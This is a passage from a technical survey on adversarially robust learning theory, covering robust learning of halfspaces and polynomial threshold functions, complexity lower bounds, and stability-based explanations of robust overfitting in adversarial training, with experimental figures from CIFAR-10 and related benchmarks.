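In an intermediate case, the learner does not know U but knows a family of perturbation sets that contains it. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) found that, with a perfect attack oracle, some classes of infinite Littlestone dimension are learnable for suitable families. They also showed that, for some classes, a learner that makes no queries can succeed only if it is allowed to abstain.

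Knowing a family that contains U can remove the need for queries, as it does for thresholds on the real line. Suppose the learner knows that U(x) is the interval from x − r to x + r but does not know r. It can place its cut halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive training point. This cut is robustly correct on the training set at the true radius whenever any cut is. The earlier calculation for thresholds holds for every cut that is robustly correct on the training set, so 37 examples are still enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The hard construction for thresholds does not apply because its perturbation sets have no common radius.

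For many other families, no single classifier suits every member, so the learner has to find out which member is the true one. If the adversary may use several kinds of perturbation at once, such as rotations and pixel shifts, the learner can query one oracle for each kind in turn.

### What a real attack lacks

A perfect attack oracle can confirm that a classifier is robust on an example, but a failed PGD search cannot. If PGD replaced the oracle, the simple learner could stop too early, and its mistake bound would not limit the remaining errors. A perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets, and only approximations exist for a set such as "images that look the same to a person".

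The guarantee for imperfect attacks does not fill this gap, because a stronger attack may defeat the same classifier. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that new attacks could break defences that had withstood older ones.

The 2021 boosting learner also constructs artificial classifiers for the oracle to attack, in order to obtain new perturbations. Gradient attacks are designed for networks with usable gradients, so they may not work on these classifiers. Bagging avoids this problem because it only asks the oracle to attack classifiers that the online learner produces. It still needs an online learner with a useful mistake bound, and Montasser and colleagues concede that their methods may not be easy to implement.

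## When can robust halfspaces be learned in polynomial time?

A learner for halfspaces under norm balls needs to run RERM only once, and how long that run takes depends on the label errors. Polynomial-time algorithms exist if some halfspace is robustly correct on every example, or if the label errors are purely random. If the errors can follow any pattern, the fastest known algorithms that output a near-optimal halfspace take time exponential in 1/r².

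### Robust consistency is a convex problem

Consider halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. (A constant input coordinate that the adversary cannot change covers the others.) Against perturbations of norm at most r, the halfspace with weights w is robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when

y(w·x) > r·(dual norm of w).

The left side is linear in w and the right side is convex, so the vectors w that satisfy this condition form a convex set. The vectors that satisfy it on all n training examples also form a convex set. Rescaling w doesn't change the halfspace, so the learner can solve the following program:

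minimize the dual norm of w, subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

The solution has the largest possible minimum margin, 1/(dual norm of w), so it withstands perturbations of any radius below that value. The program does not contain r, so a learner can use it without knowing the radius. For Euclidean perturbations, it is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard method for ordinary classification. For pixel shifts, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Adding a variable a_j for each weight, with −a_j ≤ w_j ≤ a_j, and minimizing the sum of the a_j turns the problem into a linear program. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, this program has 6,144 variables and 56,144 constraints.

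### Perturbation sets of other shapes

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel et al., 2020) extends this to perturbation sets that are not norm balls, such as all small rotations of an image. If w labels every point of U(x) correctly, it also labels every weighted average of those points correctly, so one can replace U(x) with its convex hull, the set of all such averages.

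The algorithm uses a separation oracle for U. Given x and z, the oracle either confirms that z lies in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating z from U(x). The algorithm repeatedly shrinks an ellipsoid that contains solutions w.

1. Take the centre w of the current ellipsoid.
2. For each training example, look for some z in U(x) that w mislabels. Both U(x) and the region that w mislabels are convex. A second search of the same kind, using the separation oracle, either finds a point in both or shows that there is none.
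3. If no example has such a z, output w.
4. Otherwise, every solution labels z correctly and w does not, so at least half of the ellipsoid contains no solution. Enclose the other half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

This takes on the order of N²·b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the examples. For N = 3,072, that is about 9.4 million rounds per bit, so the direct program is better for norm balls.

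The outer loop is a form of adversarial training with a perfect attack, meaning one that finds a mislabeled perturbation whenever one exists. The loop uses U only to find such perturbations, so a perfect attack oracle can replace the separation oracle.

Montasser and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any polynomial-time procedure for computing the robust loss of halfspaces yields an approximate separation oracle. To separate z from U(x), one searches for a halfspace that labels all of U(x) positive and z negative, using the procedure to check each candidate. Learning may not require such an oracle, because it does not always require computing the robust loss.

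### Polynomial threshold functions

A polynomial threshold function labels x by the sign of a polynomial p(x). If p has degree 2, the function is a halfspace whose features are the coordinates of x, their squares and pairwise products, and a constant. With N = 3,072 coordinates, there are about 4.7 million features. Without an adversary, linear programming learns such a function in polynomial time in the realizable setting.

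Finding the worst perturbation means minimizing y·p(z) over U(x), which can be hard even for degree 2. Take a graph with N vertices, and let z assign +1 or −1 to each vertex. An edge between vertices i and j contributes (1 − z_i·z_j)/2, which is 1 if its ends have different signs and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all edges is the number of edges cut. This sum has no squared terms, so its maximum over the box where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 occurs at a corner. Let p(z) be c + 1/2 minus the sum, for a whole number c. An adversary with r = 1 can perturb the input 0 to a point where p is negative exactly when the graph has a cut with more than c edges. Deciding whether such a cut exists is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut.

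Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) used this connection to derive both algorithms and hardness results in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*. They proved that no polynomial-time learner that outputs a degree-2 threshold function can robustly learn this class under pixel shifts, even in the realizable setting, assuming NP ≠ RP (that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP). They also gave polynomial-time attacks and learners for degrees 1 and 2 that replace the polynomial problem with a convex one. For degree 2 under pixel shifts, the replacement is only approximate, so a learner based on it must accept a smaller robustness radius than that of the best function.

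The hardness also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. A classical result allows exact minimization of any quadratic polynomial over a Euclidean ball in polynomial time. The ellipsoid algorithm can use this minimization to find adversarial perturbations as it searches over the feature weights. This solves the robust consistency problem for degree-2 functions under Euclidean perturbations, up to numerical precision.

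### Random label errors

Now suppose that some halfspace withstands radius r on every input, but chance flips each label independently with probability η < 1/2. The consistency program then usually has no solution. Montasser and colleagues scale the inputs to norm at most 1, restrict w to dual norm at most 1, and minimize the average of a convex loss. With s = y(w·x), the loss is

- (1 − λ)(1 − s/r) if s ≤ r;
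- λ(1 − s/r) if s > r.

For λ = 0 this is the hinge loss that support vector machines use. The hinge loss handles flipped labels badly because it penalizes large margins. Its average on an input that w classifies correctly with margin s > r is η(1 + s/r), which grows with s. With λ = η, the negative loss on correct labels cancels this growth, and the average loss is 2η(1 − η) at every margin above r. For η = 0.1, the average loss is 0.18 above r, 0.54 at margin r/2 and 0.9 at the boundary, so minimizing it pushes inputs out to margin r without favouring any larger margin. The proof sets λ slightly above η, so the learner needs an estimate of the noise rate.

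The resulting halfspace has, with high probability, robust risk at most η + ε at radius r/2. The running time is polynomial in N, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η). Montasser and colleagues state their summary theorem for the full radius r, but their proof yields r/2, which they can raise to (1 − c)r for any constant c > 0. The guarantee is therefore tolerant in the sense of the relaxed setting discussed earlier. For pixel shifts, the number of examples is of order

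log N/(ε²·r²·(1 − 2η)²).

With N = 3,072, r = 8/255 and ε = η = 0.1, that is about 1.3 million examples, ignoring constants.

### Arbitrary label errors

Without an adversary, learning halfspaces under arbitrary label errors is intractable, even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. A fixed radius r > 0 makes the problem easier because the learner competes only with the best robust risk R*. A halfspace can have low robust risk only if most inputs lie farther than r from its boundary. If inputs have length at most 1, relatively few such halfspaces differ substantially from one another.

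Matching R* exactly is still too hard. In 2000, Ben-David and Simon proved that no halfspace learner can do so in time polynomial in N, 1/ε and 1/r unless P = NP. Theorists therefore ask for a halfspace whose robust risk at the slightly smaller radius (1 − ν)r is at most

α·R* + ε,

where α ≥ 1 is the approximation factor.

*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) solves this for Euclidean perturbations, any constant α above 1 and radius 0.99r. The algorithm runs in time 2^(1/r²) · poly(N, 1/ε), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent of 2, and needs on the order of 1/(ε²r²) examples, regardless of N. For larger α, the exponent of 2 falls to about log(1/ε)/(αr)².

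A year later, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) found a simpler algorithm that also covers other norms, in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*. The algorithm starts from an online learner that makes at most M mistakes whenever some halfspace has margin r on every example the learner receives. A correct label with margin below (1 − ν)r also counts as a mistake.

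1. Ask the online learner for a halfspace w, and list the training examples on which w makes a robust error at radius (1 − ν)r.
2. With probability 1/2, stop and return w.
3. Otherwise, pick a random example from the list, give it to the online learner, and repeat, up to M + 1 times.

Let α = 1 + a, with a between 0 and 1. The best halfspace makes robust errors on some training examples, and the online learner may fail if it receives any of them. While w has more than 1 + a times as many robust errors as the best halfspace, the best halfspace is robustly correct on at least a fraction a/2 of the listed examples. Each round therefore succeeds with probability at least a/4. If every round succeeds, which happens with probability at least (a/4)^(M+1), the learner receives only examples that fit the best halfspace. It then cannot keep making mistakes, so the procedure must return a good w. The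 algorithm runs the procedure about (4/a)^(M+1) times and keeps the halfspace with the fewest robust errors.

For Euclidean perturbations, M is of order 1/(ν²r²). With r = 0.1, ν = 1/2 and a = 0.1, that gives M ≈ 400 and about 10^642 runs, ignoring constants. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in N for fixed r, but it is far too slow to use at this radius.

### Lower bounds for learners that output a halfspace

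The exponential dependence on 1/r² is nearly unavoidable for proper learners. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for every constant α, a proper learner needs time at least about 2^((1/r)^(2−o(1))), even if only its ordinary error has to be small. The proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no randomized algorithm solves 3SAT in time subexponential in the number of variables. They also ruled out polynomial-time proper learners with α = (1/r)^c for a small constant c, assuming NP ≠ RP and the Sliding Scale Conjecture, an unproven statement about how hard constraint problems are to approximate.

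Improper learners can be faster. Older algorithms match R* up to ε in time about 2^(1/r), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent and a factor polynomial in N and 1/ε. With r = 0.1, the exponent is about 10 instead of 100. However, they also need a number of examples exponential in 1/r, and their guarantee covers only ordinary error. Their output is not a halfspace in the original inputs, so a large margin does not imply robustness as it does for halfspaces. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues listed finding much faster improper robust learners as an open problem.

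### Pixel shifts are harder than Euclidean perturbations

Under pixel shifts, the online learner's mistake bound M is larger by a factor of log N. The running time of the 2020 algorithm then becomes N^(O(1/r²)) for constant a and ν, so the degree of the polynomial in N grows as r shrinks. Under Euclidean perturbations, the degree does not depend on r.

Assuming Gap-ETH, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this difference exists for proper learners. For some constant ν > 0, no proper learner with α = 1.5 runs in time f(r) · poly(1/ε) · N^(o(1/r²)) for any function f. Gap-ETH strengthens the Exponential Time Hypothesis by assuming that no subexponential algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3SAT instances from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses.

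The proof starts from the problem of choosing a label for each of K items subject to constraints. Gap-ETH rules out algorithms for this problem that are much faster than trying all combinations. A choice of labels becomes a weight vector with K nonzero weights of size 1/K. The weights merge in groups, for example of 4, if the labels satisfy the constraints, and stay separate if the labels conflict. Each training example multiplies the resulting numbers by random signs and adds them up.

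For K = 100, consistent labels give 25 numbers of size 0.04, whose signed sum typically has size 0.2. Conflicting labels give 100 numbers of size 0.01, whose signed sum typically has size 0.1. Consistent labels therefore give a margin twice as large, and both margins are of order 1/√K. A learner running in time N^(o(1/r²)) would solve the constraint problem in time N^(o(K)), which contradicts Gap-ETH. Earlier reductions tested only a few weights per example, so their margins were of order 1/K, too small for this bound.

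The constant 1.5 can be any number below 2, but the proof does not extend beyond 2 and requires a small ν. It was still open in 2020 whether a faster proper learner exists under pixel shifts when the learner only has to achieve a small ordinary error.

The table lists the guarantees for a single halfspace.

| Label errors | Perturbations | Robust risk | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | shifts by vectors from a symmetric convex set with a separation oracle | ε on the same sets | polynomial in N, 1/ε and b |
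| random, rate η | norm ball | η + ε at (1 − c)r | polynomial in N, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η) |
| arbitrary | Euclidean ball | 1.1·R* + ε at 0.9r | 2^(O(1/r²)), times a polynomial in N/ε |
| arbitrary | pixel shifts | 1.1·R* + ε at 0.9r | N^(O(1/r²)), times a polynomial in 1/ε |

### Gaussian and log-concave inputs

These lower bounds allow any input distribution, so learning may be easier when the distribution is well behaved. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) studies log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians.

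*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives hardness results, under cryptographic assumptions, for learning halfspaces through the origin with adversarial label noise, even when the inputs are Gaussian. These results concern ordinary learning (r = 0) and do not carry over directly to a fixed r > 0, because the benchmark changes. If each coordinate has variance 1, about 8% of Gaussian inputs lie within distance 0.1 of any given hyperplane through the origin. Every halfspace through the origin therefore has a robust risk of at least about 8% at r = 0.1 under Euclidean perturbations, and the learner only has to compete with the lowest of these risks.

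### When an efficient RERM is enough

For halfspaces under arbitrary label errors, the obstacle is the computational difficulty of RERM. Montasser observes that when RERM is efficient, his 2026 theorem on bagging gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting. The same holds in the agnostic setting if the learner can also compute the robust loss efficiently. Bagging runs RERM on the order of d* times, so this method takes polynomial time only if d* is polynomial in the size of the problem.

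Halfspaces meet this condition because swapping w and x leaves w·x unchanged, so each input acts as a halfspace on the weight vectors and d* is at most N. The same argument bounds d* for polynomial threshold functions by their number of features. In the realizable setting, bagging therefore extends the 2020 result of Montasser and colleagues for halfspaces. They could solve RERM for any perturbation sets with a separation oracle, but their learning guarantee relied on uniform convergence and covered only sets obtained by shifting one symmetric convex set. Bagging with the same RERM also learns efficiently for the other sets, including polygons with listed corners, where uniform convergence can fail. For degree-2 threshold functions under Euclidean perturbations, the ellipsoid algorithm solves RERM, and d* is at most about 4.7 million when N = 3,072. This bound is polynomial in N but too large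 to be practical.

In the agnostic setting, halfspaces fail the condition because RERM must find the best halfspace under arbitrary label errors, even though the dual norm makes their robust loss easy to compute. For networks of threshold units, d* is polynomial in d, but there is no efficient RERM even in the realizable setting. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete, even without an adversary, to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can fit a given training set.

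## Can the stability of adversarial training explain robust overfitting?

Capacity-based bounds cover every network of a given size or norm at once, so they give little guidance on how long to train. This matters for adversarial training because, after a certain point, further training keeps lowering robust error on the training set while robust error on new data rises, an effect called robust overfitting. Some theorists explain it through algorithmic stability, which measures how much a learner's output changes when one training example changes.

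### The best and the last checkpoint

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test error during PGD adversarial training on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10 with pixel shifts of up to 8/255, they lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update) after 100 and 150 epochs (passes over the training set). Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. In the table, "best" is the lowest test error during training and "last" is the average over the final five epochs.

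| Data set | Pixel shift | Best robust test error (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

For ImageNet, they continued training networks that others had already published. Under Euclidean perturbations the increase was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

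Early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint, removed most of the damage and erased the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training reached a robust error of 42.3% at its best checkpoint, against the 43.4% that TRADES had reported with the same architecture and attack. TRADES deteriorated to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. The best checkpoints were chosen on the test set, which is biased, but on a smaller network, choosing with 1,000 held-out training images gave nearly the same error (46.9% against 46.7%).

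No other remedy did better on its own with that smaller network:

| Remedy | Best (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| penalty on absolute weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| penalty on squared weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| blanking out part of each image | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| blending pairs of images and labels | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images with predicted labels | 40.2 | 47.1 |

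The extra images are the exception, because combining them with early stopping gave a clear gain. Their last-epoch figure varied by more than four percentage points, and Rice and colleagues attribute the gap in that row mainly to this variation. Wider networks had lower robust test error at both the best and last epochs, but the gap between the two remained.

These figures are from 2020, and the best training recipes have since changed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a network of the same type as the large one above on up to 50 million images from a generative model, a thousand times the size of the original training set. The network classifies 67.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and 67.9% with an added training signal from the generative model. The early-stopped network of 2020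 reached 56.8% against a weaker attack. One accuracy figure per network does not show how much test error still rises late in training, but the paper treats robust overfitting as a separate regime, whose remedies tend to lower ordinary accuracy when synthetic data is plentiful.

Robust overfitting persists without such data. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, again saw robust test error rise after the first learning-rate reduction on CIFAR-10. The benchmark protocol in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still selects a checkpoint by testing robustness on held-out images after every epoch.

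### Stability bounds the gap

A learning algorithm is τ-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, its expected loss on any given example differs by at most τ. The expectation is over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which it visits the data. In the robust version, the loss on (x, y) is the largest loss over inputs in U(x).

The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then at most τ. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the removed example is new to the retrained network, so that network's loss on it equals the test loss on average. The original network trained on the removed example, so its loss on it equals the training loss on average. These two losses differ by at most τ because the two training sets differ in only one example.

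Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly picks a training example and subtracts the gradient of its loss, multiplied by a step size α, from the weights. Suppose we run SGD for T steps on two training sets that differ in one example, with the same random choices in both runs.

- With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. If the loss has slope at most L in the weights, this step moves the two weight vectors apart by at most 2αL.
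- Otherwise, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually with the weights, and α is small enough, the step can't move them further apart.

The expected distance after T steps is therefore at most 2αLT/n, and the gap is at most 2αL²T/n. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved this bound in 2016. For fixed αT, it falls to zero as n grows.

### How the adversary creates kinks

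The second step of that argument fails under adversarial training, even if the ordinary loss is perfectly smooth. Suppose a model predicts the number w·x, the training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the adversary can shift x by 0.1. The ordinary loss is (w − 1)², and the robust loss is

(|w − 1| + 0.1·|w|)².

When w passes 1, the worst-case perturbed input switches from 0.9 to 1.1, and the gradient jumps from −0.18 to 0.22. If two runs at w = 0.999 and w = 1.001 each take a gradient step of size 0.1 on this example, they land at about 1.017 and 0.979, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.038. Without the adversary, the same step would shrink the distance to 0.0016.

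In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) identify two sources of such kinks. One is an example that the model already fits almost exactly, as here, where the adversary has no preferred direction. The other is a set of weights, such as w = 0 in linear regression, at which the loss has a kink whatever the data.

For convex losses, they bound the distance between the two runs by order

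α√T + αT/n,

treating L as a constant. They also constructed a smooth ordinary loss for which SGD-based adversarial training reaches this order once T is at least n. The first term doesn't shrink with n, so one has to shrink α instead. Taking T = n² and α = n^(−3/2) brings both terms down to order 1/√n. For n = 50,000, that means 2.5 billion steps of size about 0.00000009, which Xing and colleagues concede is impractical.

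### The term that more data does not remove

This bound is the same for every radius r, so it does not approach the ordinary bound as r goes to zero. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, repaired this by measuring the size of the jumps. Let L_z be the fastest rate at which the gradient in the weights changes as the input moves. Two perturbations of the same x are at most 2r apart, so switching between them changes the gradient by at most 2·L_z·r. Every step, on whatever example, can therefore add up to 2α·L_z·r to the distance between the runs. For convex losses this gives

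gap ≤ 2αLT·(L_z·r + L/n).

At r = 0, the bound reduces to the ordinary one. For r > 0, the first term grows with the radius and the number of steps but does not depend on n. A similar term, proportional to r·T, remains for nonconvex losses with step sizes that shrink as 1/t. Xiao and colleagues also constructed losses for which the distance between the weights grows at least as fast as r·α√T.

Test loss also depends on how close training comes to the lowest possible training loss. The remaining shortfall, called the optimization error, is at most D²/(αT) + αL² at the best of the first T steps, where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. Adding the two bounds gives a total that first falls and then rises with T, as robust test error does. The minimum is at

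T* = D/(α·√(2L·L_z·r + 2L²/n)).

Beyond T*, the adversarial term dominates, and Xiao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the analysis by including the data distribution in the bound. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, find the same growth with r and T for convex losses when a network of cooperating machines trains the model, and confirm it on logistic regression.

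### Remedies that follow from the analysis

If kinks are the problem, adding noise should help by making it unlikely that a step falls near one. Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and inputs before computing each attack. For linear and logistic regression on Gaussian inputs, they proved that the troublesome term then vanishes as n grows, given small steps and accurate attacks. In a simulated regression with 1,000 examples, noise reduced the 99.9th percentile of the gradient's rate of change from 323 to 234 at one noise level and 248 at another. Noise also narrowed the generalization gap of deep networks on CIFAR-10, but the theory for neural networks covers only two-layer networks trained in a restricted regime.

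Weight averaging outputs the average of the weights along the training path instead of the final weights. The distance bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its average over the path is half its final value, and Xiao and colleagues' bound on the gap also halves. Their bound on the training error stays the same. In the 2026 comparison of fast training methods on CIFAR-10, only multi-step adversarial training with weight averaging exceeded the new method's 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. This result supports using weight averaging but does not isolate its effect.

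The usual method of adversarial training fully optimizes the perturbation before each weight update. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019 to save computation, updates the weights and the perturbation together and reuses each batch m times. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) bounds the generalization gap by order (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)) for the usual method and T^(λ/(λ+1))/n for free training, with a different constant λ in each. If T grows in proportion to n, the first bound stays constant and the second falls as n^(−1/(λ+1)).

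However, λ for free training can be very large, because it grows with the inverse of the smallest input gradient, which was only about 0.001 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. For n = 50,000, the factor n^(−1/(λ+1)) is 0.004 when λ = 1 but 0.9 when λ = 99. They still measured a considerably smaller gap for free training over similar numbers of iterations. A smaller gap can also come from a higher training error, so it does not necessarily mean the network is more robust.

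A comparable stability bound holds for fast adversarial training, which takes one gradient step per attack. But the bound does not predict catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks that can occur in fast training and is distinct from robust overfitting. The strongest fast configuration in the 2026 comparison collapsed in about half of its runs until its designers added a safeguard.

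Tian and Mao trace the instability to the attack. Each PGD step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse the move. They replaced the sign with the smooth function tanh(γ·gradient). With γ = 100,000, which makes the function almost identical to the sign, robust test error rose after the first learning-rate reduction. With γ = 10, robust test error measured with the same smoothed attack did not rise.

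But the smoother attack is also weaker, since networks trained on it remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on their training images. The experiment therefore changes both the smoothness and the strength of the adversary, and under most explanations of robust overfitting, a weaker adversary would reduce it.

### Testing the explanation

Of the predictions from stability, the dependence on the radius fits the experiments best. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a fixed learning rate with pixel shifts from 2/255 to 10/255. In the overfitting phase, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The decline was nearly proportional to T at small radii and closer to √T at large ones. Both rates lie between the two bounds, but the bounds don't explain why the rate changes with the radius. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial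 Training* (2025) also finds robust overfitting severe at 8/255 and mild at 2/255.

The timing fits less well. T* depends on D, L and L_z, which are unknown for deep networks, so the formula can't be used to calculate a specific epoch. It does imply that the gap can grow only in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. In Xiao and colleagues' main experiments, the learning rate was 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, so 95% of that sum accrued in the first 100 epochs. Yet robust test accuracy began to decline around epoch 100, just as the steps became ten times smaller. This doesn't refute the upper bound, but the bound doesn't explain the onset. Robust overfitting also occurred in their runs at a fixed learning rate, so it doesn't require a reduction.

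The bound's clearest failure is that it does not explain why more data helps, although extra images are the most effective remedy in practice. If L and L_z are both 1, r = 8/255 and n = 50,000, the term in r is about 1,600 times the term in n, so ten times as much data would lower the bound by less than 0.1% at the same T. For a fixed number of epochs, T grows with n, and the bound gets worse. Tian and Mao raise the same objection to the earlier bounds and prove one that falls as 1/n when the attack responds smoothly to the weights. But for nonconvex losses, their bound also contains a sum that grows at least as fast as 2^T, so it becomes useful only when n exceeds 2^T. For attacks that use the sign function, their bound tends to a constant as n grows.

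A large upper bound does not show that the gap is large, as Tian and Mao acknowledge. The lower bounds are on the distance between weights for specially constructed losses, and two networks with very different weights can make the same errors. Xing and colleagues consider it an open question how to connect stability bounds to deep networks.

### Rival accounts

Other researchers think robust overfitting may occur because adversarial training eventually forces a network to fit wrong or ambiguous labels, which ordinary training can do with less harm. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple calculation that fitting noise creates a gap between robust training and test error. If the noise alone causes a squared test error of 0.25, the training error is 0.04, and the prediction can change by at most 0.1 within the perturbation set, then the robust training error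 is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. But this lower bound weakens as the perturbation radius r grows, so it does not explain why overfitting is worse at larger radii.

The 2025 work on cross-class features attributes robust overfitting to a shift late in training from features that several classes share to features specific to one class. Other proposed explanations are sharp minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss steeply, and hard training examples that the network eventually memorizes.

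Another possible explanation is the training objective. In the usual method, the attacker maximizes the same smooth surrogate loss that the network minimizes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead has the attacker target classification errors directly, and reports that the best and last checkpoints then perform about equally well. With early stopping, this method performs about as well as the usual ones, so it removes the late decline without improving the peak. The attack can still switch abruptly between perturbations as the weights change, so the kinks remain. If this result holds in other settings, kinks alone are not enough to cause robust overfitting.

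One could test the stability account directly by training pairs of networks with the same random choices on datasets that differ in one image, and recording when their weights separate. Measuring only the difference in their losses on the replaced image would not help, because its average is the generalization gap itself. If the account is right, much of the separation should come from steps on shared images where the attack switches direction. The separation should also increase with r and be far smaller in ordinary training. Two other experiments would distinguish this account from its rivals. Correcting doubtful labels at a fixed radius should remove the late rise if label noise causes it, but should have little effect if kinks do. Increasing n while holding T and the learning-rate schedule fixed should reduce the rise if a shortage of data causes it, whereas the bound of Xiao and colleagues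 would barely change.

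## How much of the theory reaches practical deep networks?

As with the stability account, we can compare claims from other parts of the theory with trained networks. The first is about how many examples a network needs.

### Counting weights against images

WRN-28-10, a common image classifier, has about 36.5 million weights. With 32 bits per weight, it can represent at most 2^(1.17 billion) different networks, so its VC dimension d is at most 1.17 billion. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Ignoring constants, the optimal realizable rate d/n gives an error bound of about 23,000, and even 50 million images would lower it only to 23. An error rate can't exceed 1, so neither bound is informative. Lowering the bound to 10% would take about 12 billion images.

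The true d may be far below this limit, but it is unlikely to be small enough for a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that standard networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images even with random labels. A class that can produce half of all labelings of n points has a VC dimension of at least about n/2, or 25,000 for the 50,000 training images. But d would have to be at most 270 for the leave-one-out bound of 60d/n to fall to 33%, which is about the robust error of a good network of this kind.

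A sharper distribution-free theorem could not close this gap. When d is much larger than n, every learner fails on some distributions, but networks clearly do not fail on natural images. Their success must therefore depend on properties of the images and the training method, which a bound in terms of d and n leaves out.

### Which measures track the robust generalization gap?

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly. Kim, Park and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023) on 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with pixel shifts of up to 8/255. They varied the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimizer and batch size, and whether training used augmented images, extra data or early stopping. For each network they measured the robust generalization gap with a ten-step PGD attack. The gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.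 Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none did so on more than 65% of the test images.

They then computed each proposed measure on the training set and used Kendall's τ to compare its ranking of the networks with the ranking by gap. τ is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it does not, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The middle column of the table averages τ over groups of networks with the same architecture, and the last column averages it over groups with similar loss on attacked training images.

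| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, same architecture | τ, similar training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of weights | −0.03 | – | −0.23 |
| product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| margin on attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| sharpness of the minimum | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
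| size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |

The number of weights had almost no relation to the gap. The product of spectral norms, which appears in the 2024 bound for deep networks, ranked pairs of networks slightly worse than chance. The product of Frobenius norms, which appears in the 2022 bound, did better, but only among networks of the same architecture. Its logarithm was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet18 and 140 to 200 for the larger WRN-28-10, so across architectures it mostly reflects size. With logarithms this large, a bound proportional to the product is useless unless the margin is also enormous. Path norm, computed by squaring all the weights and summing the network's outputs for an input of ones, was the best of the norms. Its τ of 0.35 means that it ordered about two thirds of the pairs correctly.

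Margin has the highest τ, but networks with larger margins on attacked training images had larger gaps, the opposite of what a margin bound suggests. This is largely due to how the gap is defined, since a network that fits every attacked training image has no robust training error and its gap is its entire robust test error. Among networks with similar training loss, τ falls to 0.13. The margin here is a difference between predicted probabilities, while margin bounds measure the margin relative to the weight norms. The result therefore does not refute those bounds, but it does mean that a large margin during training is no sign of a small gap.

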